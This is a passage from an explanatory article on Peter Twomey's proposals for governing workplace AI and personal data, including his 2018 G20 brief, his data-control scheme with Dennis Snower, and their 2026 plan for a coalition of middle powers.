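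Monitoring could be a by-product of protecting production, health or safety, but continuous general monitoring should not be the main aim of any workplace technology. This leaves room for abuse, because an employer could install cameras for safety and later use the recordings to count toilet breaks. The requirement that data be used only for its proper purposes would help if somebody outside management could enforce it.

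Twomey also wanted "many eyes", including those of experienced workers, on the data from which a system learns. He cited Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software helped child protection officials screen reports of children at risk. An official there explained that the records showed which families people had reported, not which parents had abused their children. Black families came under more surveillance, so they appeared in the records more often. A programmer could process such records without error and still produce a biased result. Employment records can have the same fault, for example where managers have disciplined one group more readily than another.

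#### Control, explanation and responsibility

The brief proposes making human control of AI mandatory and having regulators test it, but does not specify the test. A manager who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is formally in control, so a useful test would have to establish whether managers had the time, information and authority to disagree, and how often they did.

Developers would review the effects on people while building a system, and employers would plan for retraining and disruption before introducing it. Workers, former workers and applicants could demand an explanation when AI played a part in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and could appeal to a human.

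AI would also keep "the legal status of tools". A person or company would remain responsible, so an employer could not answer an unfair dismissal complaint by blaming the software. Twomey relied on work by Lorena Jaume-Palasí and Matthias Spielkamp of the research group AlgorithmWatch, who argued that an algorithm produces statements of probability, which people then interpret and act on. The principle is clearest when one company both builds and uses a system. When an employer buys the system, Twomey holds both designers and users accountable but does not say how to divide liability between them.

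#### Testing without the code

Companies often refuse to explain their systems because competitors could copy them or attackers could exploit them. Twomey proposed "algorithmic verifiability", under which a company would keep its code secret but disclose enough for outsiders to assess the system's effects independently. A tester could, for example, submit pairs of job applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores, or check whether the system rejects some groups more often than others.

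For many purposes, testing a machine-learning system is better than publishing its code. An expert may learn little from the code about how the system will treat a particular group, whereas testing can measure this directly. But testers find only what they look for, and an average across thousands of applicants does not explain why one of them was rejected. Applicants would therefore still need the right to an explanation.

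### Distance from work

Twomey's best example is an employer who wants to hire people likely to stay. The employer scores applicants on how far they live from the workplace, which seems reasonable because a long commute may lead people to quit. This counts against poorer applicants, who often live where housing is cheap and depend on public transport, even though nobody asks about their income.

In a hypothetical example, two applicants each score 80 on everything except distance, and the system deducts one point for every two kilometres. The applicant who lives 4 kilometres away finishes with 78, and the one who lives 30 kilometres away with 65. If the employer interviews only people who score above 70, the second applicant doesn't get an interview despite being equally qualified.

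This system could satisfy one of Twomey's rules, that AI should make the same recommendation for people with similar characteristics, because everyone who lives 30 kilometres away loses the same 15 points. The problem appears only under his separate requirement that employers test for bias, including bias by income. But an employer that followed his advice to collect little data would not know its applicants' incomes, so a tester might have to use average incomes by neighbourhood, which would give a rougher answer.

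The employer could also reply that distance does predict who leaves. Testing cannot settle whether that benefit justifies excluding poorer people. Twomey thought that the community's interest in preventing discrimination could outweigh a company's property rights in its software, at least enough to require the company to disclose a system's purpose, inputs and results. The brief leaves governments to decide whether the employer may keep using distance.

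He had similar concerns about older workers, because a narrow measure of output per hour would miss their experience, and about people who change careers, because a system might score them lower for an unusual history. More broadly, he worried that such systems would reinforce one another. He drew on the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who described how benefit systems, linked databases and predictive models together restricted the lives of poor people. A rejected job applicant might also score badly for credit or come under closer official scrutiny, and each result could contribute to the next.

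Twomey called this danger "algorithmic Benthamism", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the total happiness they produced. A system may work well for most people and still leave a minority with fewer chances. He therefore asked governments to review the combined effects of workplace, government and social AI on the poor, Indigenous people and other vulnerable groups. This is one of the brief's strongest proposals, because an employer testing its own software would not see the combined effect. However, the discussion of Indigenous people is thin and includes no workplace example.

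### Employers and unions

Employers have reasonable objections to the framework. Regular testing, impact reviews and human appeals cost money, and the brief does not estimate how much. A large company could spread the cost over thousands of applicants, while a small firm that buys a hiring tool may have neither the expertise nor the access to test it. Strict duties could also discourage employers from adopting systems fairer than the managers they replace. Twomey accepted that well-written algorithms could be more impartial than people and widen the pool of candidates. Verifiability answers much of the objection about secrecy, but his main answer on cost was that trust among workers would protect morale and productivity.

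The unions' case starts from the imbalance of power at work. An applicant who needs a job cannot easily refuse to hand over data, and an employee who challenges a decision may fear losing the next promotion. Unions can therefore argue that promises of good conduct do little to protect workers without binding rights and an authority that enforces them. *The Future of Work Is Here* (Posada, 2020) similarly argues that ethical frameworks alone cannot guarantee workers' rights because they lack enforcement and do not represent everyone with a stake.

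Twomey took much from unions. He cited two sets of principles from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, and quoted its demand that workplaces respect human dignity and privacy. He also drew on Microsoft, whose list closely matches his headings on fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency and accountability. The brief uses "must" and "mandatory" as a law would, but it names no penalties and the G20 cannot legislate. Posada's objection therefore applies to the framework unless governments turn it into national law.

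### What the G20 did

AI was still new to the G20, having first entered a G20 text at the 2016 Hangzhou summit, according to *How Can the G20 Use AI to Help Create Sustainable Communities* (Mariani and Dionne, 2017). Twomey offered two compatible ways forward. Think20 participants could help officials prepare a document for the G20's digital economy task force, which was due to meet on 21–22 August 2018. Ministers could also set up a group of employers, unions, AI developers, researchers, consumer bodies and officials to work out the details, including monitoring and compliance, and report during Japan's presidency in 2019. The second option would have brought the multistakeholder method he knew from ICANN into a government-controlled process.

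The G20 did not adopt a framework for AI at work in 2018. Its digital ministers met in Salta that August and focused on subjects such as digital government and the gender gap in Internet access. In their Buenos Aires declaration, the G20 leaders discussed the future of work and promised to continue work on AI.

In June 2019, under Japan's G20 presidency, ministers adopted the G20 AI Principles, and the leaders welcomed them in Osaka. The text came from a recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in May with the help of experts from government, business, labour and research. Under the principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, work safely, and have somebody accountable for it. People harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result, and governments should support workers through the transition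 to AI.

These principles overlap with Twomey's on explanation, fairness and accountability. But they are non-binding and cover AI in general, without his detailed limits on workplace data and monitoring or his proposal for verifiability. The overlap is not evidence that he influenced them, because companies, unions and governments were circulating similar lists, and he had borrowed from some of those lists.

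In 2020, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which is separate from the G20, formed a working group on the future of work that somewhat resembled the group Twomey wanted. It had 27 experts from 15 countries. GPAI (2020) described the group's task as studying real cases and developing a vision of the future, which differs considerably from drafting rules and checking compliance.

### Workplace AI law in late 2026

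The European Union has gone furthest towards making principles like Twomey's binding. Its data protection law, in force since May 2018, lets people contest significant decisions made entirely by machine and ask for human intervention. Employers can often avoid this rule by giving a manager the final say. Twomey's wording would protect more people because it covers any use of AI in hiring or dismissal.

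The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems used to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor workers as high-risk. It requires human oversight and suitable data, and employers must tell workers before using such systems. But these duties have not yet taken effect. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, reported that EU lawmakers had decided by May 2026 to delay the strictest duties for such systems, in some cases to 2028. The EU also exempted systems in use before the new deadlines, which gives employers a reason to install systems early.

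Paech wrote that the US federal government has moved towards lighter regulation and overriding state AI laws. New York City had tried something close to algorithmic verifiability in 2023, when it began enforcing a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. They do not have to release the code. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but not income, so a tool that marked down poorer applicants for living far from work could still pass.

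## Control of personal data and AI: the work with Dennis Snower

Twomey's 2018 workplace brief would have required employers to tell people what data they held about them. His later work with the economist Dennis Snower went further, arguing that people should decide who gets their data. Snower teaches at the Hertie School in Berlin and used to run the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. He and Assar Lindbeck developed a theory that explains unemployment partly by the bargaining power of people who already have jobs. He also founded the Global Solutions Initiative, which prepares policy proposals for the G20. He and Twomey lead the Global Initiative for Digital Empowerment (GIDE), a network of specialists that was based at The New Institute in Hamburg in 2022.

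Twomey also wrote *A Step to Implementing the G20 Principles on Artificial Intelligence* with Kirsten Martin, then at George Washington University. The paper builds on the G20's 2019 AI principles and calls for AI firms and data aggregators (companies that gather personal data from many sources) to operate in the interests of data subjects, the people whom the data is about. At an online conference in May 2020, Martin said the G20 should worry about firms that hold "intimate knowledge about us" and use it to target people at the moment of a decision. Twomey added that countries needed to connect their policies, according to Saudi Gazette's *G20 vital in implementing, coordinating data use and AI policy* (2020).

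The Global Solutions Initiative's *Digital society* page lists Twomey as a co-author of the brief and gives his affiliation as STASH, his data storage company. His December 2020 paper with Snower gives only his policy affiliations, although the scheme it proposes would need a lot of secure storage.

### Who pays for a free service

In *Humanistic Digital Governance*, Snower and Twomey (2020) argued that much of the Internet runs on "third-party-funded digital barter". A user gets e-mail, maps or a social network for free, and the provider collects data about her. Advertisers, political campaigners and others then pay the provider for the chance to influence what she buys or how she votes. In an ordinary shop the seller has to please the customer, who pays, but here the money comes from third parties, so the provider has more reason to serve their interests than the user's.

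Since the user and the provider do not pay each other, no price aligns the value of her data with the value of the service. She can leave, but she cannot take her contacts, ratings or history with her. She also cannot easily find out what she has agreed to. The paper cites a Norwegian consumer organisation's estimate that the terms for an average person's apps could exceed 250,000 words.

Snower and Twomey compared this with an imaginary form of slavery, "Servitude 2.0", in which slaves work for free food and shelter and may leave at any time if they give up everything they have. The comparison is fair about what users lose by leaving a platform, but it is otherwise out of proportion, because no platform holds its users by force. A later GIDE paper uses the term "digital serfdom" instead.

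Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, answered the claim that users get too little for their data by arguing that data is plentiful, while the people who can design the services are scarce and create most of the value. Snower and Twomey called this self-serving and replied that nobody can measure what each side contributes while one side works for free. That reply also weakens their claim that the data is worth far more than the services. They inferred this from the companies' wealth, but much of that wealth could come from network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join.

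They blamed the barter for distraction, anxiety and political division as well as poor privacy, and expected user control of data to ease many of these problems automatically. This is plausible for privacy but less so for distraction, because a website that shows ads without using personal data still earns more when visitors stay longer.

### Official, privy and collective data

The remedy first divides personal data into three kinds. Official data, such as a name, a date of birth or a professional qualification, is what people need for contracts and other legal business. The state or another trusted source confirms it. The person cannot alter the content but decides who may see it. Companies have to take it from a single record that the person controls. Snower and Twomey likened this record to the authoritative root of the domain name system, which Twomey had spent six years coordinating.

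Privy data concerns an individual and needs no official confirmation. Some of it is first-party data, which people produce themselves, such as photographs or a blog. Under the proposal, companies could get this data only from the person who produced it, and only on terms that person had accepted. The rest is second-party data, which others record or infer, such as a list of past purchases or a psychological profile drawn from web searches. A company could hold second-party data but could use it only in the interests of the person it concerns. That person would automatically see what the company had inferred and would decide what it kept.

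Collective data is information that members of a group agree to share for a defined purpose. A "data commons", a legal body similar to a cooperative, would look after it. The members would set the terms, and trustees would have a legal duty to serve the members' interests.

People can refuse to hand over first-party data but have to rely on a company's good conduct for second-party data, so the boundary between the two matters. The proposals are inconsistent about where a phone's location data belongs. The 2020 paper puts it in both groups. *Implementing Humanistic Digital Governance* (Snower and Twomey, 2021) treats it as first-party data, and a year later *Implementing an Individual-Empowered Data Governance Regime* (Twomey and Snower) moves it to second-party data. Location can reveal where someone sleeps, prays or sees a doctor, so a law would have to settle which group it belongs to.

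Official data is also meant to give users bargaining power. A company needs a customer's verified details to open an account, so her representative could withhold them until the company accepted terms for all her other data. But an advertiser doesn't need her legal name if it can recognise her phone. Snower and Twomey saw this gap, compared it to tax evasion, and wanted legislation to close it. Regulators would then have to find hidden identifiers inside companies' systems, which is much harder than checking where a company obtained a name.

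### One patient's records

Suppose Anna has diabetes. Her name, date of birth and patient number are official data. When she visits a new clinic, it takes them from the record she controls. The glucose readings she types into an app are first-party data, and her terms might let the app chart them but not sell them.

The diagnosis and test results from Anna's doctor are second-party data. The doctor may use them only for her benefit, with exceptions such as reporting a notifiable disease. An advertising network that guesses from her searches that she is diabetic has the same duty. It must show her the guess, and any advertisement based on it could carry a notice saying so. The network could not defend itself by claiming that Anna benefits from relevant advertisements. Snower and Twomey compared that argument to a doctor collecting data on patients so that they hear only about the prescriptions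 he gives them.

Anna might also join a patients' data commons that licenses records to medical researchers. She could later withdraw her data, but this would not undo completed research or easily remove her records' influence from an AI model trained on them.

The scheme protects Anna less well against an insurer that offers a discount to customers who share their records. She is free to refuse, but if most healthy people accept, the insurer can take her refusal as a sign of illness and charge her more. Her control over access then does little to protect her unless the law also limits what insurers may ask for.

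### Access instead of ownership

In 2020 Snower and Twomey wrote of "digital property rights". The Global Initiative for Digital Empowerment later dropped this approach. *Making Humane Markets Work in the Digital Age*, its submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, advised the UN to avoid the legally complex debate about who owns data and asked instead for a right to control who has access to personal data and on what terms. This is more workable, because one piece of data often concerns several people. A message between two friends, for example, has no obvious single owner, but the law can still regulate what a company does with it.

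Changing the legal form does not satisfy critics who think that privacy should not be for sale at all. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) rejects the treatment of personal data as a tradable commodity, arguing that human dignity cannot be reduced to calculation. Snower and Twomey can reply that their scheme would require companies to act in people's best interests, as defined by human rights law, whatever the contract said. But people's representatives would also negotiate payment, and a poor person has more reason than a rich one to accept money for health records. The objection holds unless the law prohibits some uses of data even when people agree to them.

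### A duty to the data subject

The duty on companies follows rules that already apply to doctors and lawyers, who know far more than their clients and could exploit them. A company might interpret a user's interests to suit itself, so Snower and Twomey proposed an objective test based on the European Convention on Human Rights and European law on professional relationships. Auditors would check compliance against common standards, as they do with company accounts. This would be a large change for a service funded by advertising, which would have to put its users first while earning its income from people who pay to influence them.

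Others have since proposed similar duties. In *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, Czarnocki (2025) wants to refocus European data protection law on a "duty of loyalty" and to simplify the AI Act in return, with light rules for organisations that pose little risk. MyData (2025), a partner in GIDE's seminars, asked the European Commission to define a category of human-centric companies, using criteria that include such duties, and to favour these companies in public procurement. MyData's version would be easier to introduce, but the companies that profit most from exploiting data would have little reason to join.

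van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022), in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, distinguish models in which citizens control their data from models in which someone else looks after their interests. Snower and Twomey want both. The two can conflict, for example when a person wants to publish her medical history and the company holding it thinks this would harm her. The proposals do not settle whose view should prevail.

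### Representatives

Few people have the time or knowledge to negotiate with a large platform, so GIDE wants skilled representatives to bargain for groups of users, as unions do for workers. In *Rebalancing Digital Markets*, Arias González, Snower and Twomey asked G20 governments to accredit these representatives and give them a legal duty to their clients, on the model of regulated financial advisers. The representatives would negotiate how companies may use their clients' data and what the clients get in return. Clients or their representatives could also go to court if a company broke the terms. At present, overloaded data protection authorities handle enforcement, and companies often treat fines as a running cost.

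An adviser who earned a share of the payments would have a reason to recommend selling more data, so accreditation would need strict rules on fees. The advisers would also need clients, and people who never read an app's terms may not bother to appoint someone to negotiate them. GIDE conceded part of this in its UN submission, where it said it expected Europe's new laws on sharing data through intermediaries to have little practical effect without economic and social incentives. It also listed the representatives' independence, reach and oversight as unsolved problems.

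Collective lawsuits give some reason for optimism. Freshfields, a law firm, attributes the growth of data claims to well-funded claimant firms, greater public awareness and new procedures, including a Dutch law on collective damages. But joining a lawsuit requires much less of people than choosing a permanent representative. Representation would probably work best through organisations that people already belong to, such as unions, farm cooperatives or patients' groups. In a related proposal, Pollicy (2025) calls for African states to support collective negotiation nationally and regionally.

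### What GIDE asked of AI developers

GIDE wanted its principles to cover the companies that build AI as well as those that use it. Developers would have to respect them when collecting personal data for training, not only when a finished system handles a user's data. One reason was that data can become personal after a company has collected it. City sensors may gather anonymous data that has little legal protection, and a machine-learning system may later use it to draw conclusions about a particular person.

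GIDE therefore asked developers to build "human-needs-first" features into their algorithms, so that people would have the same protection whatever the data's legal status. It hoped these features would also provide automatic oversight of the agreements that representatives negotiated. It wanted the UN to lead work on the next set of AI principles through an open process like the one used in Internet governance. The submission does not define a human-needs-first feature or explain how to test for one. It is vaguer here than Twomey's 2018 brief, which at least proposed that outsiders measure a system's effects.

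### A coalition of middle powers

In 2020 Snower and Twomey expected good rules to spread mainly by attraction. They considered EU law closest to their principles and thought business would move to Europe as that law improved. By 2026 they wanted countries to enforce the rules together.

In *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, Snower and Twomey (2026) argue that existing regulation does not fit AI's autonomy, its "compositionality" or the concentration of power in the industry. An autonomous system acts without a person approving each step. A compositional system combines parts that may come from different companies and countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for harm. Concentration gives a few firms a strong position against any single regulator. Snower and Twomey consider worldwide coordination infeasible and national regulation insufficient, and propose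 a coalition as the second-best solution.

The intended members are middle powers, states such as Canada or Australia that have real economic or diplomatic weight but are not superpowers. In *Coalition-Based AI Governance for Middle Powers*, its announcement of a seminar that Snower and Twomey were due to give on 23 April 2026, the Global Solutions Initiative advises these countries not to wait for a global consensus "that may never arrive". The seminar was part of a monthly series, *Digital Rules, Human Values*, which GIDE organised with MyData, the Global Solutions Initiative and CIGI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, are also pessimistic about present negotiations but think a crisis could still bring countries together.

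The coalition's rules would be based on control, accountability and protection. Judging by the earlier proposals, control means that people and their representatives decide who gets their data. Accountability means that companies submit to audits and answer for how they use the data, and protection means safeguards against manipulation, especially for vulnerable people. Members would apply the rules through compatible technical standards, infrastructure for controlling data and coordinated enforcement.

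Snower and Twomey propose three layers of enforcement: trade-based compliance, "soft-power" monitoring and "hard-power" sanctions. For example, a coalition might admit a foreign AI assistant to its markets only if the company accepted the terms that users' representatives had negotiated. Monitors could publish evidence of any breach. If the breaches continued, the members could jointly fine or exclude the company, and a user in one country could seek redress for a decision the company had made in another.

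### Whether the coalition would have leverage

American and Chinese companies might refuse. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported figure, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. No coalition of middle powers could match the American investment. Trade pressure also works in both directions. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives describes 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups submitted to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Limits on moving data across borders drew the most complaints.

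A coalition can still influence these companies without outspending them if they want its members as customers. Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where control and reliability matter more than cost. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technically capable middle powers could also gain authority by running certification and audits, because the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) identifies bottlenecks in the AI supply chain as a possible source of bargaining power for small coalitions.

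The EU shows that a large market can make foreign companies change how they handle data, but the EU has a common legislature and court. A looser coalition would have to hold together while sanctions deprived its own citizens of popular services and invited American retaliation. In *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, Dye (2026) doubts that middle powers share enough ideology to sustain a deep alliance. This doubt applies more to sanctions than to common standards, which members can adopt without confronting anybody.

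### National capacity or the United Nations

Other 2026 proposals call for middle powers to build their own AI capacity. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, such as specialising in one part of the supply chain or aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. It also warns countries to keep control of promising companies, citing Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind for more than $500 million. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries pool specialised data, research and some model training.

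National capacity, unlike rules alone, gives a country something to fall back on if a foreign supplier withdraws. It does not by itself protect users, because a domestic company funded by advertising would have the same reasons to collect their data. National capacity and rules can be combined. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a coalition needs pooled computing power to make its commitments credible. In *Reconstructing Global Cooperation in a Neorealist Moment*, which Snower's Global Solutions Initiative published, Meyer, Kastrop and Klasen (2026) want a "Third Pole" of middle powers that would build digital infrastructure and cooperate on defence.

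The UN route would give more countries a voice. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes the UN's model as multistakeholder and answerable to all states rather than to one government or industry. But Chatham House finds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts have made this worse. Because the UN works by consensus, it also risks agreeing only on what its least willing members will accept. Critics made this criticism of the Global Digital Compact, to which GIDE had sent its proposals.

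The UN has a better claim to legitimacy, though. In a critique of a different plan, for a coalition of democracies, the Toda Peace Institute argues that those who have to obey rules should help shape them. It notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspection system included rivals as well as friends, but acknowledges that compliance is harder to verify in biology and cybersecurity. Poorer countries outside Snower and Twomey's coalition could face trade conditions they had no say in. Developing countries raised a similar objection at the UN summit to rules from a Californian corporation. The coalition could partly answer this objection by letting any country join on published terms and giving new members a vote on later changes.
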